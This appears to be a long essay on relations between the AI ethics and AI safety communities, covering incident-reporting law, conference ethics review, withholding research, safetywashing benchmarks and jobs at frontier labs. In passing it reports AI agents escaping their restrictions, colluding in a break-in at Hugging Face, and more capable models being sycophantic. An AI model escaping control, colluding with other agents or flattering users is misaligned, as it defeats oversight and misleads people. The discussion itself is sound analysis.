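Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more limited proposal in 2021, borrowing the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Researchers could support the same AI policy without agreeing on why it is right, just as judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a sentence.

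A law requiring developers to report serious incidents to a public agency would be a good joint cause, because the two communities could campaign for it without discussing the probability of extinction. Safety researchers would want reports of AI agents escaping their restrictions, which would show how control fails, and ethics researchers would want records that people harmed by a chatbot or a hiring tool could use in court. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of a takeover by superintelligence, also support compulsory reporting and could join the campaign.

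The two communities would disagree again over how to define "serious". If the law covered only incidents that caused a death or a large financial loss, the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, since the agents opened only five customer datasets. A law limited to systems that escaped their developers' control would miss the hiring tool, which does what it was built to do. The tool may not even produce an incident, because each rejection looks ordinary and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of them. The bill would need separate triggers for damage and for loss of control, and regular audits for harms that build up unnoticed.

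A legislature could include all of these. But if the new agency had ten investigators, someone would have to decide how many should study escaped agents and how many should audit hiring software, and the original dispute would resume. Both sides would still be better off than without the law, because otherwise there would be no investigators at all.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data suggest that researchers have made little use of this opportunity. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that build bridges, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do so and seven of the 26 that confront the safety community. Some ethics researchers evidently care about the subject but raise it mainly when confronting the safety community.

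### Working on the same problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from research problems the fields already share. They leave aside whether the communities could reconcile their philosophies, and say that reconciliation might be neither possible nor desirable.

In their most promising example, both groups ask whether a test measures what its designers claim. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, come without a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe, a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true, may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. About three quarters of the papers in the rare modes raise questions of this kind. An auditor of hiring software and a researcher testing models for deception could use the same standard of evidence even if neither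 thought the other's topic important.

Another shared problem is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Silva found researchers reporting that filters against toxic language can work badly for minority dialects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add the mathematical result that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone. If a company assigns the two tasks to separate teams, each could undo some of the other's work. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time, which would at least expose the conflict. They also want conferences to create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together.

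The least explored problem is how AI systems behave in groups. Only six papers in the rare modes discuss it. Safety researchers worry that agents which are harmless individually could collude, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages. Ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components will all fail in the same way. If most large employers used the same model to sort applications, someone it wrongly rejected could be turned away by all of them. Investigating either concern requires methods for studying a whole population of systems, because testing one model at a time isn't enough.

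This is the most practical of the proposals, because two researchers could start right away, but it is also the least ambitious. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose problems on which cooperation looked possible and deliberately left out cases where the fields' goals might be incompatible. A theory of good testing would help both fields, but a funder would still have to decide which systems to test first.

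### The companies as a common opponent

Shared distrust of AI companies might unite the two communities more quickly than shared research. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a very small number of companies drive the development of dangerous AI, and that it is wrong to blame humanity as a whole. Governments and citizens have restrained corporate power before, as when the United States broke up its great trusts in the early twentieth century. An ethics researcher might make a similar argument. Gebru has made concentrated power central to her criticism of AI, and Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked it among the most severe risks.

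The coalition could extend beyond researchers. Texas Public Radio describes a populist right within President Trump's movement that thinks the powerful AI companies he has allied himself with could harm the American economy. Opponents of AI regulation already have a political fund, Leading the Future, founded by Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it.

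People who agree that the companies are too powerful may still want opposite remedies. An ethics researcher might want a court to split a large AI company into five, or want models that anyone can download and inspect. A safety researcher who fears a race might think five competitors would be worse than one, and might object to openly published models because nobody can recall them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this conflict over openness even among papers that try to bring the two communities together. Some stress the danger of misuse, and others the danger of depending on a company that may change its mind.

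An alliance against the companies is therefore most likely to last if it keeps to measures that don't depend on how many companies there should be. Liability for damage, whistleblower protection and outside audits would restrain one large firm or five smaller ones.

### Reasons to stay apart

Some people would rather keep the subjects separate. Yudkowsky objected when officials and companies began to use "AI safety" for everything from extinction to biased image generators. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as saying that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also wanted people to be more precise. Others feared that once safety included diversity, conservatives would dismiss all of it as "woke AI", and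 measures against biological weapons would lose support too.

Precision is a good reason to keep separate names, but it doesn't justify campaigning separately. Doctors distinguish cancer from heart disease and still lobby together for hospitals. The political worry is more serious, because each member of a coalition takes on the other members' opponents. The ethics community would face this risk too, since endorsing a warning that most people considered absurd might make its evidence about facial recognition easier to ignore.

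One community might also absorb the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may borrow the other field's language as cover without changing their own methods. A company could rename its alignment work "responsible AI" and mention fairness in the introduction without changing the work itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, and Albergotti reports that Google moved 90 per cent of one ethics group into its trust and safety team. The move might give the ethics researchers more influence over products, or it might leave nobody whose main job was ethics research. Finding out would require comparing what the researchers worked on, and how often the company took their advice, before and after the move.

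Two separate communities may also find more failures than a merged one would, because researchers trained in different traditions notice different ones. A merged field with one set of reviewers might reject work that most of them found odd. This is a good argument against merging conferences and grant committees. It is a weaker argument against reading each other's work, because if 95 per cent of papers barely discuss the other field, researchers are far from having too much in common.

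Funding is the hardest obstacle to joining forces. Suppose safety researchers could persuade a government to give them 40 million dollars by campaigning alone, while a joint campaign with ethics researchers would raise 100 million for the two fields to divide equally. Safety researchers would get 50 million from the joint campaign, so they should join. If it raised only 70 million, they would get 35 million and should campaign alone. A community gains money by cooperating only if its share is larger than what it could have raised by itself, and neither side can know this in advance. Cooperation is less promising when the funders are private foundations with fixed budgets, because money given to one field is more likely to be taken from the other.

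### A big tent or a small one

The alarm of September 2026 made these questions practical for people who campaign on AI safety. They could form a broad coalition open to anyone who wants AI to do less damage, or a narrow one for people who believe that it may destroy humanity.

In an October 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the view that extinction is imminent and the view that those who warn of it are lying. They think the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and make AI less safe. Yet they agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes.

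Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. In 2019, shortly before COVID-19, an expert panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because hardly anyone in that field studies how one failure could spread across the whole internet. They say Amodei's fear of swarms of agents taking over the internet deserves at least some study. But they see AI as making existing dangers worse, and they object to treating a danger such as engineered disease as a problem that alignment could solve.

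Narayanan and Kapoor could support a safety campaign for better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A narrow movement would lose them, and probably many public health and security experts too. A broad one could include them, but they think warnings of extinction do harm, and some other members would be campaigning precisely to give those warnings. Stix and Maas's kind of agreement works for a single bill but is harder to sustain in an organisation that has to decide every day what to tell journalists.

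Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern about AI from its salience, meaning how it ranks against other issues. Many people say they are worried about AI when asked, but in Gallup's polls only about half a per cent name it, or technology generally, as the most important issue. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the public paid attention only when Coxon talked about extinction.

Getting attention is different from getting people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on them. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post adds that the largest protest ever held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people. The trial took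 place before the break-ins and the resignation, and people often say they will act and then don't. Still, the result suggests that a movement that wants many supporters could gain from campaigning on the ethics community's subjects.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a wider movement on similar grounds. For years, safety advocates relied on long blog posts and private meetings with executives and officials. The article suggests they may have to give up some control over their message. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, some activists want to copy the climate movement's appeal to the general public.

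Leicht replies in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would be hard to steer. The policies that would reduce the danger keep changing, for example as Chinese models become more competitive or as developers gain more from the computing power used to answer questions than from the computing power used in training. Members who had marched for a limit on training might not accept that the limit no longer mattered. This objection applies more to slogans about particular technical rules than to demands such as liability or outside audits, which would remain useful through most such changes.

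Leicht suggests in another essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, that safety advocates should form several groups with different allies. One might work with politicians who are tough on crime and security, and another with trade unions. They would then not need a message that pleases everyone, and a scandal in one group would do less damage to the others. But the groups could work against each other, for instance if the security group supported surveillance that the unions opposed.

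A commenter on the forum post *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thinks the safety community chose the wrong allies years ago. If its members had joined the political left, the commenter argues, they would have been more suspicious of commercial motives and would have worked against the AI companies from outside, instead of taking jobs there, as many did. But the same commenter says that much of the left now regards AI as a scam. People who think AI doesn't work would be difficult allies in a campaign to restrain it because it is dangerously powerful.

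A joint movement would also have to decide who speaks for it. According to Prospect, Bender complained that after Coxon's resignation journalists treated people from the industry as the experts, whether they were hopeful or terrified, and ignored critics or labelled them sceptics. If the movement sent only former employees of AI companies to television interviews, ethics researchers would be part of a campaign that repeated the problem they object to. Sharing media appearances would take no money from research, so it would be an early sign of whether either community was serious about cooperating.

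## What researchers owe for the effects of their own papers

A researcher can decide what to do about her own papers without waiting for either community to organise. Suppose she has written a program that can imitate anyone's voice from a ten-second recording. It could give a man with throat cancer his own voice back, but it could also help a fraudster ring a pensioner and pretend to be her grandson. The fraudster is to blame for the fraud, but most people would think the researcher has some responsibility too.

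A researcher might have a duty to foresee the harm her paper could cause, to disclose it, and sometimes to withhold or delay her result. How far each duty goes depends on what would be lost by fulfilling it and on how large a part other people's choices play in the harm.

Researchers can't predict everything that strangers will do with their work, but anyone who builds a voice imitator can think of its use in fraud within a minute. Someone who invents a better training method for all kinds of models can predict much less about who will use it and how.

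Researchers who publish a voice-cloning program can describe its risks in a few paragraphs, and banks that accept a customer's voice as a password need that warning. But the warning shouldn't be detailed enough to show thieves how to rob those banks. Withholding the program is a much greater sacrifice, because people who have lost their voices to throat cancer couldn't use it to speak in their own voices again. If another laboratory is about to publish a similar program, withholding this one would protect pensioners from voice fraud for only a few weeks. Researchers therefore have a duty to withhold work only if it could cause serious harm and there is some reason to think that withholding it would prevent or postpone that harm.

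### From impact statements to ethics flags

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to describe the potential broader impact of their work, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss bad outcomes as well as good ones. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the rule. NeurIPS also said it might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was.

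*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects 1,898 statements from accepted papers and compares them by subject, country and type of institution. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 closely, looking at whether authors expected good or bad consequences, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended to prevent harm. The statements covered bias, privacy, labour and the environment, among other subjects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises such research as showing that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations.

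NeurIPS dropped the separate section after a year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) explains that authors could discuss negative effects wherever it suited the paper. The discussion counted towards the page limit, which NeurIPS raised from eight pages to nine. The organisers told reviewers to reward authors for admitting problems. In 2025 NeurIPS still didn't require a section called "broader impacts".

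NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review, which it had piloted in 2020. Ordinary reviewers flag papers that may have ethical problems, and specialists then read them. Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* test, was one of the organisers in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. All eight papers met the conditions. The table shows how many papers reviewers flagged in 2021 and later, using figures from NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS' fact sheet for 2024.

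| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main conference only) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

These figures are a poor guide to how many papers had ethical problems. In 2021, two committees each reviewed the same 882 papers as part of an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If both had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about half a paper, so the reviewers were responding to real features of the papers. But each committee flagged only about 13 per cent of the papers the other had flagged.

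The specialists also disagreed. When two of them read a flagged paper, both found a problem in about 39 per cent of cases, neither did in 35 per cent, and they split in the rest. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because they thought the results were badly presented. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report checking 115 papers by hand because nobody had said what was wrong with them. They found no apparent problem in 103. They also searched for words such as "surveillance" and found papers that reviewers should have flagged.

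Under the current rules, conferences rarely reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that they only advise the committee. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code of ethics, but in such cases it has invited authors to revise and resubmit. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, expects authors to identify and discuss the risks directly associated with their work. According to its *Research Ethics* page, speculative risks from general-purpose methods "need not be addressed comprehensively".

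ACL, the main conference on language processing, handles submissions through ACL Rolling Review. Authors answer questions about responsible research in the submission form, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Editors flag papers for ethics review early. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) say that the ethics committee accepted 28 papers conditionally that year and rejected none, although it would have rejected several that had already failed on technical grounds. NAACL, its North American counterpart, accepted seven conditionally.

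More recent numbers are harder to compare. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs asked for statistics from several conferences to estimate how many reviewers they would need. NeurIPS' fact sheet for 2025 gives the number of ethics reviewers, 641, but not the number of flagged papers.

### What authors do after a flag

A conference can improve research without rejecting anything, provided that authors act on the criticism. Nishi and colleagues tested this at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews. Reviewers there flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues looked for flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found 446 that the authors had later made public in a new version. They then compared the versions:

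- In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern.
- In 153 they had mainly changed how they described or discussed the work.
- In 76 (17 per cent) they had changed the research itself, for example by removing names from a dataset, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. One author said in an interview that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". But only three of the 25 authors Nishi and colleagues invited agreed to talk, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this attitude is.

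The 17 per cent probably understates how responsive authors were, because some flags were mistaken and needed no change. If about a third of ICLR's flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, roughly 300 of the 446 papers needed changing. The 76 would then be about a quarter of those, assuming no authors responded to a mistaken flag. The study also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Even so, most authors who received justified criticism seem to have left the research as it was.

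Timing is a plausible reason, because by the time reviewers see a paper, the researcher has collected her data and run her experiments, and it may be impossible to get consent from thousands of people afterwards. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review projects before the full paper exists. They also want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag. This disclosure would stop authors from escaping a criticism by submitting elsewhere, but the flags are so unreliable that the new reviewers would have to judge the concern for themselves.

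### Tying a review to grant money

In 2020 Stanford University began a trial of an Ethics and Society Review to review projects earlier. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial. Like other American universities, Stanford already had a board to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules such boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A researcher who develops surveillance software from public data may therefore need no approval from such a board.

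At one university, researchers applying for funding from a large AI institute add a short statement to their proposals. They name the main risks to society, the principles they'll use to reduce them, and how their design follows those principles. One example is an AI system meant to keep students from dropping out. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk, so the researchers bring in an expert on inclusive education and test how well the system works for different groups.

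The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. Professors from fields such as medicine, philosophy, history and computer science then read the statements and may ask for changes. The institute keeps the final decision, but it releases the money only after the applicant completes the process.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked applicants for at least one further exchange on all the large proposals and 29 per cent of the small ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

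These results are encouraging, but they come from researchers describing a process that controlled their funding, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. The 58 per cent also isn't comparable to the 17 per cent at ICLR, since saying that a review influenced a design is much easier than changing a finished study. Early review still has a clear advantage, because a project is easier to change before the work begins.

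Other funders have reason to copy the idea. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funding bodies usually ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. But a company that pays for its own research doesn't apply for grants, so this method can't cover much of the work on frontier AI.

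### Holding a result back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue almost any passage of text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

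The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the precaution may have worked or the danger may have been exaggerated. The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, and it got the field used to the idea that a laboratory might not publish everything at once. But because of the copy from Brown, OpenAI could control access to such a model for only about six months.

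Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain when publication helps attackers more than defenders. This depends largely on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge by themselves. They think AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defenders. A company that learns of a flaw in its browser can repair millions of copies within days, but no similar repair can protect pensioners from a scammer who imitates a familiar voice.

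The voice program shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose another laboratory will publish something equivalent in six months, and banks need four months to stop accepting voices as passwords. If the researcher warns the banks now and publishes in four months, fraudsters will never be able to use her program against them. Teaching the public to distrust a familiar voice might take ten years, and she can give them at most six months by not publishing.

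Withholding also does harm, even when it works. Buolamwini and Gebru were able to find the errors in commercial gender classifiers because they could use the products. If a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders can't repeat its tests and have to take its word that the model is fair or safe. Universities that can't afford to train a large model lose the most. A group in Ghana that couldn't build a model from nothing could adapt a published one to a local language that the big companies ignore.

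In its *Code of Ethics*, NeurIPS asks authors to share what others need to reproduce and examine their work, which can include the code, data and model. It also asks them to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Such controlled access is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to decide who can be trusted, and a famous university will probably qualify more easily than the group in Ghana.

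A researcher who is unsure can publish later, whereas she can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours delay when she can name a specific danger and somebody who could use the time to prepare for it. It isn't a good reason for secrecy in general, because almost any result might conceivably help a criminal. She can also divide the result. The banks and the public need to know that ten seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice, and she can tell them that without publishing the program. (If she works for a company, her employer may make the decision for her.)

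### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The voice program has an obvious misuse. Some safety researchers worry instead that their methods for making a model safer may also make it more capable or easier to sell. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count that as a harm.

Learning from human feedback is the usual example. A language model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To correct this, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict people's choices, then adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly. Christiano, Amodei and others developed the approach in 2017, partly because it lets people convey a goal that nobody can write down in full.

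In 2022 OpenAI's researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The smaller model also invented fewer facts and produced somewhat less toxic text, though it was no less biased. OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT, so safety researchers' work on making language models better behaved also helped turn them into a product, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI.

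A defender could reply that the technique is fairly simple and companies had strong reasons to look for it. If companies would have found it a year later anyway, the safety researchers are responsible only for bringing the boom forward by a year. The researchers also gained a method that others could test and criticise on real systems. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on the value of an extra year of preparation, which nobody knows.

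In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examine a related problem. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. A company could do this by training a bigger model and advertising its higher score on a safety benchmark, if that score rises whenever models become more capable.

To find out which benchmarks have this weakness, Ren and colleagues took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as logic, mathematics and medicine. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weights, *PC*₁, that best separated the models. If *B* is the table of results, with one row for each model, then model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

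They then checked whether the models came in the same order on each safety benchmark. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 2. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, is

1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They called a correlation below 40 per cent low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 67.5 per cent.

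| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
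| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Several benchmarks that safety researchers used to measure alignment were therefore close to ordinary capability tests. Three commonly used bias tests were not, though two others, Winogender and one version of BBQ, had correlations with capability above 75 per cent. More capable models knew more about morality, as measured by ETHICS, but were also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

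A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and models' general capabilities suggests that the scores will improve anyway as companies build better models, which weakens the case for assigning scarce safety researchers to it. It doesn't prove that work on the benchmark speeds up capabilities. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. The models tested, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral, are old by now, and the correlations may have changed.

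Comparing different models can also hide a method's effect on a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated confidence comes to the truth. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, so it provides almost no information about safety beyond what accuracy already provides. But a researcher who applies two methods to the same model may be able to use the score to see which one makes the model's confidence more realistic.

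A researcher could check her own safety method by measuring both harmful behaviour and general ability before and after she applies it. If harmful answers fall and mathematics scores stay the same, she has some evidence that the method mainly improves safety. But this check can miss commercial effects. Learning from human feedback would have passed easily, because it made GPT-3 slightly worse at some standard tests, yet it did a great deal to make language models saleable. A researcher who worries about the pace of AI also has to consider who would buy the improved model.

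### Whose concerns the procedures serve

Conference ethics review mostly covers the ethics community's concerns. In 2023, reviewers flagged 395 papers in the NeurIPS main track, 122 of them for discrimination or bias and 91 for privacy and security. They could also choose categories such as legal compliance and inappropriate applications, but they had no category for loss of control or for making AI more capable in general.

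These rules cover some extreme risks. NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether anyone could use their technology to injure or kill people, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Stanford's panel often raised harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that people could use a helpful result to do harm. The rules deal with misuse and fairly direct accidents. The better training method would probably pass all of them, and ICML's exception for speculative risks seems to fit it exactly.

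Even with the right categories, ethics researchers may not get what they want, as the unchanged papers at ICLR show. Withholding results has so far mattered more to the safety community, and many ethics researchers distrust the practice because it leaves companies to judge their own systems.

A conference could add a category for research that speeds up AI, but it would cover too many papers to be informative. A narrower category might work, such as one for papers that help a model recognise when it is being tested or get around its restrictions. Reviewers could identify these papers, and authors could often reduce the risk, for example by warning developers before publication. Withholding a general method achieves little when hundreds of other researchers are working on the same problem, so slowing a whole line of research would take an agreement among many laboratories.

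## Whether to work at a company that builds frontier AI

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research faster.

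If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams doubted that George should take it, and it troubled him that a theory could make the answer look obvious. Under that theory, it doesn't matter whether George develops a weapon himself or lets someone else do it, but most people feel specially responsible for what they do themselves. George has also built part of his life around his convictions, and Williams thought that asking him to drop them whenever other people's plans changed the calculation was an attack on his integrity.

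A researcher who fears a catastrophe is in a similar position when a frontier AI company offers her a job. She can ask what would happen if she took the job, and also whether she is prepared to take it. Her case differs from George's because an AI company makes useful products as well as dangerous ones and employs people to prevent harm, so she might join to act on her convictions.

### How much difference one hire makes

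George's colleague relies on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a researcher declined it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it".

Suppose a company offers our researcher a post in capabilities research, where she would do 100 units of work a year. The next candidate is 90 per cent as good, so he would do 90. If the company would certainly hire him in her place, she adds only 10 units. If it would leave the post empty, she adds all 100. When the probability that it would hire him is *q*, she adds on average

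100 − 90*q*,

which is 55 units if the chances are even.

George would slow the research down by taking the job, because his rival is keener than he is, but our researcher would probably speed it up, because companies try to hire the best candidate. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, makes this point in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024). It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of good people. In that case *q* may be well below 1, and she adds much more than the 10 units.

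Replaceability also reduces the good she would do in a safety job, and here the next candidate's other plans matter too. Suppose the company offers her safety work, and she could instead do 80 units of good at a non-profit that tests models. If she declines, the company gets 90 units from the next candidate and the non-profit gets 80 from her, a total of 170. If she accepts, she does 100 units at the company. The total is then 172 if he takes the non-profit job, where he is again 90 per cent as good as her and does 72 units. But if he goes to write software for a bank, the total stays at 100, which is 70 less than if she had declined. She is unlikely to know which he would do, and 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

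Glover used a story about a hundred bandits to show that even a tiny contribution to harm counts. The bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has now taken a noticeable amount from anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry.

80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who argues that one more AI researcher makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so another would increase their number by only a six-thousandth. But if 6,000 researchers together brought a dangerous system forward by a year, people would have a year less to prepare, even though each researcher would account for only about an hour and a half. The adviser's better argument is that a safety-minded person might learn enough in such a job to do far more good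 later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't reject it completely.

Replaceability therefore affects how much harm or good a researcher does, but it doesn't settle whether she should do work she believes is wrong. Glover was suspicious of people who refuse to take part when their refusal changes nothing, because they may care more about their own virtue than about the victims. Williams would say that George isn't being vain when he acts on his convictions, because they are part of who he is. Someone who sides with Glover still needs to be sure that her refusal would change nothing, and in a field short of skilled people it often would change something.

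### Reasons to join

The most practical reason to join is that a researcher inside a company can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Some work exists only inside these companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about AI systems that seek power, left a foundation after nearly seven years to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case a better one wouldn't help. He still thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn a great deal about how companies really make decisions.

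One objection to joining is that the public may never benefit from what a researcher discovers there. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns applicants that a contract may forbid them to share important insights about alignment outside the company. A secret safeguard can still protect people if the company that has it builds the dangerous model, but it is useless if a rival does. An applicant can ask what the company has published lately and who decides what it publishes.

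Some people join hoping to influence the company's decisions. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience" by raising concerns with colleagues, complaining internally or resigning, but says this shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job. An employee who argues badly can also make caution look foolish. The charity is more hopeful that one company can influence another. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within a year.

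That example supports a broader argument that if someone is going to build the most advanced AI, it should be people who take the danger seriously. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. He thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like.

But every company can say this about its competitors. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, complained that his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. George at least has a rival who really doesn't care about the weapons. If the rival had also taken the job to keep out somebody worse, both would be developing weapons that neither wanted. A defender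 can reply that one company can't end such a race by dropping out. That may be true, but then the company should be trying hard to get everyone to slow down together, and an applicant can check whether it is.

### Reasons to refuse

According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of jobs at these companies speed up the development of more powerful systems. The organization includes sales, fundraising and communications because they bring in money for the next model. It advises people who worry about catastrophe to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that has acceleration as a primary effect.

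Safety jobs are harder to judge, because methods that make a model obedient can also make it more useful and easier to sell. A commenter in the discussion *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning* argues that if researchers can solve alignment at a frontier company, one more person working on it will do far more good than any harm from speeding up AI development. This argument depends largely on whether alignment can be solved there. Someone who thinks that no company has a workable approach, as the post about software engineers maintains, will expect little benefit to set against the harm.

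Another reason to refuse is complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. A person can be complicit even if their contribution makes no difference, so the fact that someone else would take the job doesn't fully justify taking it. Carlsmith accepts most of what a critic making this argument would say. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk on everyone. He joined Anthropic because he thinks the effect of his own work matters more than whether the company does good overall.

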